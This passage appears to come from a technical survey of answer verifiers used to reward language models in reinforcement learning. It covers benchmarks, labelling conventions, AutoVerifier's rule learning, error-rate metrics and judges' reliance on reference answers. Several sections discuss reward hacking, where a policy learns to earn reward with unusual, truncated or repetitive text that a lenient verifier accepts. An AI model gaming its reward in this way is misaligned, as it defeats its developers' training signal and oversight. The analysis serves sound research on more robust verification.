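The benchmarks mostly avoid questions whose verdict would be debatable. Yan and colleagues exclude proofs and open-ended questions, and suggest that proofs need specialised methods such as the formal language Lean. *CompassVerifier* also excludes both, as well as numerical answers whose acceptable margin of error is unclear. This last exclusion would probably rule out the earlier question about two people sharing a job, because its reference answer is rounded.

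Leaving these questions out makes the labels more trustworthy, but training data often contains them. A developer who keeps them cannot assume that a verifier's benchmark error rates will hold during training, particularly for rounded answers. The sets also don't give partial credit. A response that solves two of three subproblems normally counts as incorrect, even if a teacher would give it most of the marks.

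The responses are also limited to outputs from models released in 2025 or earlier and artificial variations. More importantly, none of the benchmarks collected responses from a policy while it was training against the verifiers under test. Such a policy may learn to earn rewards with text that ordinary models rarely write, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks cannot detect this kind of reward hacking. VerifierBench comes closest, with 199 invalid responses that test whether a verifier recognises a response that has broken down, but these did not come from a policy training against the verifiers either.

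## Who decides whether an answer matches the reference?

People label the answers in these benchmarks and have to decide whether √8 is acceptable when the reference is 2√2, or 6.42 when it is 6.46. The benchmark teams used different labeling methods and had different rules for such cases, so a verifier can lose points for following a convention that its developer would have chosen.

### How the teams agreed on a label

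Yan and colleagues used four annotators, ranging from undergraduate to master's level, and two doctoral students as arbiters. At least two annotators labelled each item independently. If they disagreed, an arbiter reviewed their labels and decided. The annotators had an hour of video training, but the written instructions explain only how to use the labelling screen, not when two answers are equivalent.

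For the ordinary set, annotators started from a verdict by Llama-3.3-70B and corrected it where necessary. This saves time, but people may accept a plausible verdict that they would not have reached themselves. They evidently overruled the model fairly often, since Llama scores only 83% on the finished set. For VerifyBench-Hard, the team hid the models' verdicts from the annotators.

Li and colleagues had two annotators label each response and a third person review it. Two annotators then cross-checked a random sample of 800 items, 200 per subject. Agreement between annotators was 0.88 to 0.92. If this is the share of matching labels, they disagreed on 8–12% of the responses. If it is a chance-corrected statistic such as Cohen's kappa, they disagreed on about 4–6%, given that 45% of the responses are correct. Discussion settled the disputed cases, so the final labels should be better than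 one person's. Still, a gap of a point or two between verifiers is small compared with the disagreement between trained annotators.

For VerifierBench, models voted first and people labelled the cases still in dispute. *CompassVerifier* reports that annotators also had to write a reason for every label, which later made it possible to list the rules they followed.

Zheng and colleagues also started with votes from five models. At least two experts, each with a bachelor's degree or higher, then labelled the items on which the models disagreed most, and a third joined if the experts disagreed. Only items on which all the experts agreed went into SCI-VerifyBench. This requirement makes the labels more trustworthy but probably removes many items on which reasonable people apply different conventions.

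### Where the rules conflict

*CompassVerifier* catalogues 35 "error patterns". Each describes a situation that verifiers get wrong and gives the right label, which is Correct for 11, Incorrect for 17 and Invalid for 7. Many are uncontroversial. A response that contains only program code and no result is incorrect, and so is an interval that includes the wrong endpoint. In one benchmark item, a model sorting 17 words alphabetically put "octennial" before "ocean", which makes the whole answer incorrect.

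Other cases depend on which rule the annotator or the verifier applies. Most of the examples below are invented, but the rules come from the four teams' guidelines and prompts:

| Question | Reference | Response | Reason to accept | Reason to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplify √8 | 2√2 | √8 | SCI-VerifyBench: each form can be turned into the other | VerifierBench: the question asked for simplification |
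| How long is the rod? | 10 cm | 10 m | VerifyBench (Yan et al.), judge prompt: ignore units | VerifierBench: the lengths differ after conversion |
| How many days does the job take? | 6.46 | 6.42 | VerifierBench, one prompt: within 1% | VerifierBench, two other prompts: values must match when rounded |
| Which solvent suits this reaction? | Ethanol | A polar protic solvent | SCI-VerifyBench, rewriting prompt: same class of solvent | VerifyBench (Li et al.): not a name for ethanol |
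| A question in three parts | 2, 5, 7 | Finds all three but boxes only 7 | VerifierBench: correct answers in the working count | VerifierBench: the number of final answers is wrong |

**Simplification.** VerifierBench accepts √8 for 2√2 if the question only asks for a value, as in one of its items, but rejects an unsimplified answer if the question asks for simplification. Yan and colleagues list rejecting unsimplified expressions as a typical verifier mistake, without making an exception for questions that ask for simplification. Zheng and colleagues treat two answers as equivalent if one can be transformed into the other. Applied literally, this rule would reward a policy for answering "Simplify √8" by copying √8 from the question, much like the copied inequality that Math-Verify rejects by default.

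Li and colleagues accept a chemical's formula, common name or systematic (IUPAC) name, so NaCl matches sodium chloride. This is sensible unless the question asks for a particular kind of name. If it asks for the systematic name of acetic acid, the reference is "ethanoic acid", and a response of "acetic acid" only repeats the question. Zheng and colleagues' prompt for rewriting answers to naming questions lists these two names as equivalent. Their experts may have caught the cases where a synonym is wrong, but a verifier trained to accept every synonym would not.

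**Units.** VerifierBench accepts a different unit if the quantity is the same after conversion. The judge prompt in VerifyBench (Yan et al.) lists units as an irrelevant detail, along with approximation and the form of the expression. The human annotators would presumably not have accepted 10 m for 10 cm, so a judge that followed the prompt could be marked wrong for accepting it. In SCI-VerifyBench, the prompt told the response models to leave the unit out of the boxed answer, so the verifier has to infer it from the question or the working.

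When a reference lists several answers, the question determines whether a response must give all of them. If the reference is "2, −2", the response "2" is correct for "Find a solution of x² = 4" but incorrect for "Find all solutions of x² = 4". VerifierBench has a rule for each case, and a verifier needs the question to determine which one applies.

According to the VerifierBench catalogue, a response with more decimal places than the reference is incorrect if it rounds to a different value. Two of the team's three prompts for reasoning judges apply roughly the same rule, while the third allows a 1% tolerance. If the team also used these prompts to find disputed responses for VerifierBench, some items may have entered the benchmark because the prompts differed.

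Li and colleagues mark a response as wrong if it derives the right result but then gives a different final answer. VerifierBench also counts only the last answer when a response changes its answer, whether the change is from right to wrong or from wrong to right. But for questions with several parts, one entry in its catalogue accepts answers scattered through the working, while another rejects a response with the wrong number of final answers. Two careful annotators could apply different entries to the same response. A verifier that receives only the boxed answer could not apply the more lenient entry, because it does not see the working.

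### The third label

In one of the 199 VerifierBench items labelled Invalid, a model has to calculate how fast a falling droplet of lead loses heat, and its response stops mid-word. Four of the catalogue's seven entries for this label cover faulty responses: truncated text, garbled text, endless repetition, and refusals or requests for more information. The other three cover damaged questions or references, such as a reference with missing parts.

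Putting both kinds under one label is odd. The team's prompts instruct the verifier never to doubt the question or the reference, so a verifier that follows them cannot report a damaged reference. Yan and colleagues avoided the problem by dropping any item that an annotator marked as unsuitable.

*CompassVerifier* argues that invalid responses need separate treatment because they are particularly prone to reward hacking. The team found that general-purpose judges often overlooked repetition and truncation. If a judge sometimes accepts such text, training would reinforce every token of it, and the policy could learn to produce more. This is plausible, but the team did not train a policy to test it.

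The team counts Invalid as Incorrect in its main results. This makes no difference to the reward, since both normally earn zero, but it does affect what the benchmark can show. A verifier that accepted all 199 invalid responses and made no other mistakes would score 92.9%, higher than any verifier in the team's comparison, but it would be dangerous to train against.

The three-label results only partly fill this gap. GPT-4.1's average accuracy falls from 81.1% with two labels to 74.4% with three, while CompassVerifier-32B's falls from 90.8% to 89.4%. The drop mostly reflects confusion between Incorrect and Invalid, which would not change any reward. The share of invalid responses that each verifier accepts would be more useful for assessing reward hacking, but neither accuracy score measures it.

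A separate label would also help during training. A sudden rise in invalid responses could be a sign that the policy is breaking down or that the length limit is too short. The developer could also leave truncated responses out of the group. Otherwise, if only one response in a group of four is correct and another is cut off, a zero reward gives the truncated response an advantage of −0.58, even if it would have reached the right answer.

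### Learning the conventions from mistakes

Zhao and colleagues, who introduced AutoVerifier in August 2026, observe that many of these conventions are unwritten and try to learn them from the verifier's mistakes. They call these conventions the verifier's inductive biases, meaning the assumptions it needs to decide cases that the question and reference leave open.

Their example compares 1 + 3.14 with 1 + π. Suppose a garden consists of a square with sides of 1 metre and a separate circle with a radius of 1 metre. Its area is 1 + π, or about 4.1416 square metres, and 1 + 3.14 is about 0.04% less. That answer is wrong if the question asks for the exact area, but fine if it asks how much turf to buy. A 1% tolerance accepts it in both cases and the 0.01% tolerance in Xin's cascade rejects it in both, so each gives the wrong result for one of the questions.

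AutoVerifier builds its rules from 5,000 labelled examples, drawn partly from existing verifier datasets such as VAR's training set. It repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current verifier on the examples and collect the cases where its verdict differs from the label.
2. Group the mistakes by type of answer and type of error, leaving out groups that rest on a single example.
3. Have a language model, GPT-5.5, write a rule card for a group. The card specifies when the rule applies, how to compare the answers, when to abstain, and which examples support or limit the rule.
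4. Turn the card into a short program if the comparison is mechanical. If it needs judgment, add the advice to the prompt of the fallback model.
5. Test each program by replaying the examples. It must decide its supporting examples correctly, avoid mistakes on similar counterexamples, add something new, and cause no new errors in the full set.

After ten rounds, Zhao and colleagues froze the system. The programs check a new response first and return Correct, Incorrect or no decision. If they all return no decision, the fallback model, GPT-5.4-Mini, classifies the response. Neither model's weights change at any point.

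One card covers a response that omits the unit. The question asks for a torque in newton metres, the reference is 6.79 Nm and the response is 6.79. The rule accepts the response because the question specifies the unit, but it abstains if the response contains several final numbers. Another card covers the genotypes AaCCRr and AaCCrr, which differ only in the case of one letter. Case matters in genetics, so a program that converts everything to lower case would wrongly treat the two as equal.

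The replay test matters because many proposed rules are too broad. On 200 archived proposals, the full set of tests accepted 20 and let through no errors. Without the replay of all examples, the remaining tests accepted 51 and let through 17 errors.

### Better verification or a closer fit?

GPT-5.4-Mini with AutoVerifier's prompt averaged 91.29% on four benchmarks (both sets from Yan and colleagues, VerifierBench and SCI-VerifyBench). Adding the programs raised the average by 1.76 points to 93.05%. Most of the improvement came from the programs, since the new prompt had added only 0.26 points over the benchmarks' own prompts. The programs decided 2,665 of the 8,295 items and corrected 149 of the model's mistakes, and their verdicts matched the label every time.

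That perfect record measures agreement with the 2,665 labels, so the programs reproduced any errors in them. Still, one set of programs served all four benchmarks, whose rules partly conflict, probably by abstaining wherever they conflict. Simpler shortcuts, such as accepting any exact match of final answers, decided only 502 items and got 18 of them wrong.

Zhao and colleagues also removed one group of rules at a time to see how much accuracy fell:

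| Rules removed | Fall in average accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Invalid or conflicting outputs | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice and yes-or-no answers | 0.33 |
| Numbers and units | 0.26 |
| Unusual boundaries and formats | 0.21 |
| Symbolic mathematics and intervals | 0.21 |
| Finding the final answer | 0.20 |
| Text and sequences | 0.13 |

The largest drops come from rules that hardly anyone would dispute, such as rejecting a final "No" when the reference is "Yes". Numbers and units, the group closest to the π example, account for only 0.26 points. Most of the gain therefore seems to be better verification. There is less evidence that the method can learn contested conventions, which was the original motivation for it.

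The team examined 80 cases in which the final system still disagreed with the label, 20 from each benchmark. They attributed 53 to labelling problems or ambiguity and only 27 to the verifier. If the same proportion held across the 7% of items on which AutoVerifier is counted as wrong on average, it would make real errors on only about 2% of items. This estimate is rough, because the sample is small and the team was judging its own system. But if it is approximately right, further gains on these benchmarks could come largely from predicting the annotators' choices.

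The same concern applies to CompassVerifier, which turned its catalogue into 34 templates and used them to generate about 24,000 training examples. These examples alone raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on VerifierBench from 84.0% to 86.4%. Since the catalogue came from the same labelling effort as the benchmark, some of that gain may come from learning the team's conventions.

A developer whose training questions follow other conventions would need different rules. Someone who wants exact answers can find the AutoVerifier rule that accepts 3.14 for π, change it and replay the examples. Making the same change to a trained verifier would probably require new labels and another round of fine-tuning.

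## How are verifiers scored, and how well do the best ones do?

Most papers on verifiers report accuracy, which combines the false-negative rate (FNR) and the false-positive rate (FPR), weighted by how many responses of each kind the benchmark contains. If a share π of the responses is correct, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi\,(1 - \text{FNR}) + (1 - \pi)\,(1 - \text{FPR})$$

On VerifyBench (Yan et al.), half the responses are correct, so both error rates count equally and accuracy is simply (1 + J)/2.

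### Accuracy on an unbalanced set

On VerifyBench-Hard, exact matching scores 70.8% according to Zhao and colleagues, and GPT-4o scores 72.6% according to Yan and colleagues. Rejecting every response would score 70.9%. The two verifiers differ much more on the balanced set, where exact matching scores 50.6% (J = 0.01) and GPT-4o scores 93.2% (J = 0.86). Exact matching evidently rejects almost everything. GPT-4o judges ordinary responses well but does much worse on the disputed ones in the hard set.

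A set with so many incorrect responses favors strict verifiers. Math-Verify beats GPT-4o on VerifyBench-Hard, 76.0% to 72.6%, although it trails by 26 points on the balanced set. The filter probably also helps Math-Verify, because it selected responses that are hard for language models, rather than rule-based verifiers, to judge.

Suppose two verifiers each make 200 mistakes on VerifyBench-Hard. One errs only by accepting wrong answers and the other only by rejecting right ones:

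| | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses accepted | 291 of 291 | 91 of 291 |
| Incorrect responses accepted | 200 of 709 | 0 of 709 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 28% | 0% |
| False-negative rate | 0% | 69% |
| F1 | 74% | 48% |
| J | 0.72 | 0.31 |

The lenient verifier would reward more than a quarter of the wrong responses, while the strict one would reward none of them but would withhold the reward from more than two thirds of the right ones. The lenient verifier has the higher J, and Gupta and Joshi explain that the training signal scales with J. However, J weights both error rates equally, so a developer who expects the policy to learn to trigger false positives might still prefer the strict verifier.

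### What F1 adds

The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives, it works out to

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

*CompassVerifier* puts more weight on F1 than on accuracy because F1 takes precision, recall and class balance into account. The F1 formula leaves out true negatives, so a verifier that rejects everything scores zero. But a verifier that accepts everything would score 45% on VerifyBench-Hard and 67% on a balanced set, so F1 also depends on the mix of labels.

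Accuracy and F1 are more useful together than alone because we can calculate the two error rates from them. Accuracy gives the total number of errors, and F1 then gives the number of true positives. The table below does this for the VerifyBench-Hard results that *CompassVerifier* reports. The last three columns are calculated, so they are approximate.

| Verifier | Accuracy | F1 | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J |
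|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, VerifyBench prompt | about 63% | 50.0% | 37% | 37% | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, CompassVerifier prompt | 78.5% | 61.7% | 14% | 40% | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3, CompassVerifier prompt | 81.8% | 62.2% | 6% | 49% | 0.46 |
| Su and colleagues' 7B verifier | 82.4% | 68.9% | 11% | 33% | 0.56 |
| xVerify-8B | 83.2% | 70.7% | 11% | 30% | 0.58 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 89.7% | 81.1% | 5% | 24% | 0.71 |

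DeepSeek-V3 and the verifier from Su and colleagues differ by less than a point in accuracy, but DeepSeek-V3 accepts about half as many wrong answers as the other verifier and rejects nearly half of the right ones. CompassVerifier-32B, the most accurate verifier in the table, still rejects about a quarter of the correct responses. Its false-negative rate in training should be much lower, because the responses in this test are disputed ones.

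The two rows for Qwen2.5-72B show that its accuracy was 15 points higher with the CompassVerifier prompt than with the prompt from VerifyBench (Yan et al.). Nearly all of the gain came from fewer false positives. The model accepted about 100 wrong responses instead of roughly 260, while the number of correct responses it rejected hardly changed.

F1 scores from different papers may not be comparable. Zheng and colleagues and *CompassVerifier* both report an accuracy of 83.2% for xVerify-8B on VerifyBench-Hard, but they report F1 scores of 79.6% and 70.7%, respectively. Zheng and colleagues also report an accuracy of 88.3% and an F1 of 85.9% for CompassVerifier-32B. By the formula above, those scores would require 355 true positives, but the set has only 291 correct responses. Zheng and colleagues probably averaged the F1 for correct responses with the F1 for incorrect ones, which would explain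 most of their figures. When most responses are incorrect, this average is usually higher than the F1 for correct responses alone.

### The standing in August 2026

The highest accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard in Yan and colleagues' results table is 87.9%, reached by both gpt-oss-120b and CompassVerifier-32B. Their text instead gives the highest as 72.4%, which is Qwen3-4B's score and slightly below GPT-4o's. That sentence is probably left over from an earlier version of the paper that tested fewer models. Quoting it would understate the best verifiers' accuracy on this benchmark by 15.5 percentage points.

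The broadest recent comparison is the one that Zhao and colleagues published with AutoVerifier. It covers four benchmarks (accuracy in %):

| Verifier | VerifyBench (Yan et al.) | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench | VerifierBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVerifier with GPT-5.4-Mini | 96.75 | 92.43 | 89.92 | 93.11 |
| AutoVerifier with Qwen3-4B | 96.40 | 92.43 | 86.44 | 91.20 |
| CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B | 96.60 | 91.90 | 89.70 | – |
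| SCI-Verifier-8B | – | 90.30 | 86.28 | 93.01 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, benchmarks' own prompts | 96.30 | 90.29 | 86.76 | 90.77 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.55 | 87.90 | 86.24 | 90.80 |
| xVerify-8B | 91.95 | 83.10 | 80.16 | 80.80 |
| Math-Verify | 66.95 | 76.00 | 60.32 | 59.92 |
| Exact matching | 50.55 | 70.76 | 46.68 | 61.52 |

Zheng and colleagues trained SCI-Verifier-8B. *CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) presents CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. It can run Python code and convert units before it gives a verdict, so it can calculate whether two expressions are equal.

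AutoVerifier with GPT-5.4-Mini scores highest on all four benchmarks, but the top systems are practically tied. It leads the next-best system by 0.15, 0.53, 0.22 and 0.10 points, or three to six responses per benchmark. The 95% confidence interval for its score includes the runner-up's score on every benchmark, and on VerifyBench-Hard that interval runs from 90.6% to 93.9%.

The result on VerifyBench-Hard is even less certain because Zhao and colleagues scored only 978 of the 1,000 items. AutoVerifier got 904 of them right. Its score on the full set could be anywhere from 90.4% to 92.6%, depending on the 22 missing items, and CoSineVerifier's 91.9% falls inside that range.

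The verifiers at the top of the table are clearly better than those at the bottom. On the balanced set, the best J is 0.94, compared with 0.85 for CompassVerifier-32B and 0.34 for Math-Verify. For the other benchmarks, Zhao and colleagues publish neither the overall F1 nor the two error rates, so a developer can't work out how many wrong answers AutoVerifier would reward. Its 74 errors on VerifyBench-Hard could mean a false-positive rate from zero to about 11%.

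Newer general-purpose models don't necessarily score higher. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests several of them on 316 items from VerifyBench-Hard. With the reference answer in the prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 89.2%, Kimi-K2.6 84.8% and GPT-5.2 82.3%. With this few items, the margin of error is about four points, and refusals and inputs that were too long counted as mistakes. Even so, GPT-5.2 did no better than the much older GPT-4o, which scored 84.6% on the full set in Feng and colleagues' tests. The prompt is a likely reason, since adding a grading rubric lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score to 81.3%.

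### Which answers stay hard

Formulas, equations, sequences and answers with several parts cause the most trouble. *CompassVerifier* breaks down the results on VerifierBench by answer type, with every model giving its verdict without written reasoning:

| Answer type | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o F1 | CompassVerifier-32B accuracy | CompassVerifier-32B F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 80.0% | 81.9% | 96.2% | 97.0% |
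| Short text | 79.7% | 54.4% | 88.4% | 79.8% |
| Several parts | 63.7% | 37.0% | 93.6% | 89.2% |
| Sequence | 86.8% | 35.4% | 93.2% | 74.6% |
| Number | 63.6% | 29.5% | 80.9% | 74.7% |
| Formula | 67.2% | 11.0% | 79.9% | 71.4% |

GPT-4o rejected more than nine in ten of the correct formulas, which is much worse than its 67.2% accuracy suggests. Its accuracy and F1 imply that it accepted only about seven correct formulas, and the benchmark must contain at least 93, because Qwen3-30B-A3B, another model tested, accepted that many. GPT-4o still reached that accuracy because most of the formulas are wrong, and rejecting every formula would have scored between 65% and 73%.

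The same kind of calculation shows that a verifier that rejected every sequence would score between 85% and 90%. GPT-4o's 86.8% on sequences, its highest score, falls within that range. To accept a sequence, a verifier has to compare it with the reference element by element.

CompassVerifier-32B does much better on answers with several parts but still has trouble with formulas and numbers. Its advantage may be smaller on other benchmarks because its training data and VerifierBench came from the same collection of responses.

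The ordinary VerifyBench (Yan et al.) shows some of the same weaknesses. Qwen3-32B gets 95.8% right overall but only 87.5% on equations, while GPT-4o drops from 93.2% to 78.1%. The equation figures are rough because they seem to rest on 64 responses. Both models also score below their averages on formulas and short texts that match the reference in meaning but not wording. When a numerical answer has several values, GPT-4o gets 87.1% right and Qwen3-32B 96.8%. Yan and colleagues find that models often reject such answers because the values are in a different order, even when the order doesn't matter.

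Mathematics and physics are the hardest science subjects for verifiers. Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-5 scores 90.4% on general questions in SCI-VerifyBench, 82.6% in mathematics and 74.6% in physics. It scores below 50% on the rewritten reference answers in those two subjects. A verifier has to factor or expand some of these expressions before it can compare them. However, the benchmark favors items on which models disagreed with the experts, so GPT-5 would probably do better on a random sample of rewritten answers.

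To find the causes of such disputes, Feng and colleagues had three models judge each response three times. They kept the roughly 63,000 responses on which the nine verdicts were not unanimous and had language models sort them by type of error. Calculation errors made up 25% of the disputes, mismatches in answers such as sequences 20%, and wrong formats and incomplete answers 16% each. Truncated, garbled and repetitive responses together made up less than 0.2%. These figures are shares of the disputes, not error rates. Still, the large share of calculation errors supports the team's decision to give its verifier a Python interpreter.

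### The same verifier with different scores

A verifier's score can vary more between papers than between rival verifiers. On VerifyBench-Hard, Qwen2.5-72B scores 62.4% in Yan and colleagues' tests and 85.2% in Zheng and colleagues', largely because the prompts differ. Qwen3-4B scores 72.4% and 83.4% in the same two papers, 80.3% in Feng and colleagues' tests, and 90.4% with the prompt that Zhao and colleagues developed for AutoVerifier. With that prompt, Qwen3-4B, a small model with no special training for verification, beats the 87.9% that Yan and colleagues report for CompassVerifier-32B.

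No single prompt is best for every model and benchmark. Zheng and colleagues tested several verifiers with their usual prompt and with an altered one, which they adapted from xVerify's prompt so that the verifier could reason first (accuracy in %):

| Verifier | VerifyBench-Hard, usual prompt | VerifyBench-Hard, altered prompt | SCI-VerifyBench, usual prompt | SCI-VerifyBench, altered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
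| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 88.7 | 75.4 | 78.2 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 85.9 | 79.5 | 70.3 | 78.1 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 88.3 | 84.7 | 78.0 | 81.0 |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 90.3 | 89.7 | 86.3 | 85.5 |

With the altered prompt, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 lost 13 points on VerifyBench-Hard but less than two on SCI-VerifyBench, while gpt-oss-20b got worse on one benchmark and better on the other. Zheng and colleagues suggest that general-purpose models have no built-in standard for when two answers are equivalent and have to take one from the prompt. This fits the benchmarks' conflicting labeling conventions, since a prompt that states one benchmark's conventions may contradict another's. A developer using a general-purpose judge should therefore test the exact prompt on labeled examples from the training questions.

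Trained verifiers also depend on the prompt. When the prompt changed, SCI-Verifier-8B lost less than a point on either benchmark, but CompassVerifier-7B fell from 87.5% to 80.3% on VerifyBench-Hard. *CompassVerifier* reports no scores for xVerify or the verifier from Su and colleagues with Yan and colleagues' prompt, because neither model followed its instructions at all.

Something besides the prompt probably explains some of the differences between papers' scores for the same verifier on SCI-VerifyBench. CompassVerifier-32B scores 78.0% in Zheng and colleagues' tests, about 85% in Feng and colleagues' and 86.2% in Zhao and colleagues'. xVerify-8B scores 75.2%, 78.1% and 80.2%, in the same order. If the prompt were the cause, xVerify-8B's scores should also vary on VerifyBench-Hard, but they are between 83.1% and 83.3% in every paper. The items or labels in SCI-VerifyBench may have changed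 after the first tests, or the teams may have given the verifiers different parts of the response.

This affects the August 2026 ranking. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, SCI-Verifier-8B scored 8.3 points higher than CompassVerifier-32B on SCI-VerifyBench. In Zhao and colleagues' table, its lead is only 0.04 points, because the table compares SCI-Verifier's original score with a much higher one for CompassVerifier. These figures don't show how large the lead would be if both verifiers ran under the same conditions.

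## Do verifiers follow the reference answer or their own knowledge?

A language model used as a verifier can compare a response with the reference answer, but it may also know the answer or be able to work it out. If its own answer matches the reference, the verdict is the same whichever it uses. But both reference answers and models are sometimes wrong, so a developer needs to know which answer the verifier follows when the two differ.

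### What the reference adds

Yan and colleagues ran twelve general-purpose judges on VerifyBench (Yan et al.) with and without the reference answer in the prompt. Eleven of them lost between 5.6 and 19 points. Half of the judges are shown here (accuracy in %):

| Judge | With reference | Without reference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 | 78.9 | −16.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 93.8 | 80.2 | −13.7 |
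| Qwen3-4B | 92.0 | 74.4 | −17.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3 | 75.0 | −8.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1 | 62.1 | −19.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2 | 44.5 | +0.4 |

For Qwen3-32B, J falls from 0.92 to 0.58 when the reference is removed. Qwen3-4B with a reference is 12 points more accurate than Qwen3-235B-A22B without one, although the larger model has nearly 60 times as many parameters. With or without a reference, Llama-3.2-1B does worse than guessing. The prompt without a reference also leaves out the instructions on how to compare answers, which may account for a small part of the drop.

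*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports an even larger effect. A judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on incorrect answers) was 91.9% when the prompt included the reference answer and 64.5% when it included neither the reference nor any background knowledge. Part of this gap arises because correct answers in this test repeat the reference.

Without a reference, the judge has to find the right answer itself. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, describe this with a simple model. The judge privately solves the question, gets it right with probability c, and accepts a response if it matches the judge's own answer. If there are k possible answers and the judge's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, it accepts a share c of the correct responses and (1 − c)/(k − 1) of the incorrect ones, so

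$$J = c - \frac{1 - c}{k - 1}$$

On four-option questions, a judge that solves 60% would have a J of 0.47, and one that solves 25% would have a J of zero. With free-form answers, two wrong answers rarely match, so J is close to c. The formula overestimates J if the judge and the policy tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely if they come from the same model family. It can also underestimate J, since some errors are easy to spot without solving the question. In the team's measurements, judges without a reference did no better than chance on research mathematics but gave usable scores on graduate-level science.

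Ordinary reward models also score responses without a reference answer. Yan and colleagues gave six of them the benchmark's 1,000 pairs of responses and counted how often the correct response got the higher score (guessing would give 50%). Four general reward models scored 62–70%, compared with 89–93% on RewardBench, a standard preference benchmark. Two domain-specific models scored 76% and 78%.

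### Giving the judge a wrong reference

These results show that judges use the reference, but not whether they follow it when it conflicts with their own knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026) tested this by replacing the reference answers with wrong ones for about 3,450 factual questions from NaturalQuestions-Open, PopQA, SciQ and FreshQA.

A random swap replaces the reference with another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as another person's name. A plausible swap replaces it with a believable mistake written by GPT-5. For example, the original reference for who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup is Gianluigi Buffon. The random swap is Joyce John II, who is not a footballer, and the plausible swap is Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. The researchers kept only plausible swaps that all the judges in the study considered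 wrong.

GPT-4o then wrote two responses to each question, one giving the original answer and one giving the swapped answer. Each judge graded both responses against each reference. A verdict counted as right if it accepted a response that matched the reference in the prompt or rejected one that contradicted it, whether or not the reference was true.

The study covered thirteen judges: three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models. On SciQ, a set of science questions, random swaps lowered the accuracy of eleven judges by 40 to 60 points. The exceptions were the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B, which lost 14 points, and GPT-5, which lost two. Lee and colleagues conclude that accuracy drops substantially for all judges, but GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset. Plausible swaps lowered accuracy less. The largest drop was 22 points, for GPT-4o on SciQ, and on PopQA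 no other judge lost more than six points.

An accuracy drop can mean that the judge rejected responses that matched the wrong reference, that it accepted true answers that contradicted it, or both. The results for SciQ show large differences between judges (share of responses accepted, in %):

| Judge | Random swap: matches reference | Random swap: true answer | Plausible swap: matches reference | Plausible swap: true answer |
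|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 8.2 | 99.8 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 94.4 | 25.4 | 97.2 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 92.7 | 76.0 | 96.0 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47.1 | 76.9 | 97.3 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3 | 57.9 | 94.1 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4o | 14.0 | 14.5 | 60.5 | 6.3 |

When the reference is wrong, a judge that always followed it would accept every response that matched it and reject every true answer. GPT-5 came close to this. GPT-4o rejected most responses of both kinds after the reference was randomly swapped, so it neither followed the reference nor substituted its own answer. Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba used as a judge in training Qwen3, often accepted the true answer even though it contradicted the reference. Some of this is leniency, because it also accepted 31% of the plausible wrong answers when the reference was right.

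### Is the judge's knowledge the cause?

Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to the judges' reliance on what they learned in training. Consistent with this, judges failed more often when the swapped reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and less often on questions about fast-changing facts, which a model is less likely to know firmly. When the team replaced Shere Khan with Bing Russell as the reference answer to a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that the reference was incorrect and rejected the response that matched it.

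Another of the team's tests complicates this explanation. They took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. Accuracy was nearly the same with either reference. The judges can therefore follow a swapped reference that matches their own answer. But they followed the original reference about equally well, so a difference from their own answer is not enough to cause the failure. Judges probably fail only when they are confident that the reference is wrong, or when the reference is absurd. Some of the differences in this test were also slight, such as "secularism" instead of "separationism".

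*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) reports a related problem with GPT-4o as a judge of answers based on a supplied passage. On 50 examples, its chance-corrected agreement with people was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between people. In one case, the passage recommended motor oil for toothache and the reference answer was "Yes", meaning that home treatment is possible. GPT-4o rejected a response that repeated the passage's advice, on the grounds that the advice was dangerous. The sample is small, and many people would hesitate over that response too.

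### Which prompts help

Lee and colleagues tried several prompts with GPT-4o. The table shows how many points of accuracy it lost after a swap, averaged over the four datasets:

| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| Instruction to use only the reference | 24.2 | 12.3 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 34.2 | 16.0 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 39.3 | 7.6 |
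| Reasoning, with a majority vote over several runs | 41.1 | 5.7 |

Directly telling verifiers to ignore outside knowledge removed about a third of the loss from random swaps but little of the loss from plausible ones. Prompting for written reasoning reduced the loss from plausible swaps by more than 40% but slightly increased the loss from random ones. Real answer keys probably contain both believable errors and absurd ones, such as an answer copied from the wrong row, so neither prompt fully solves the problem.

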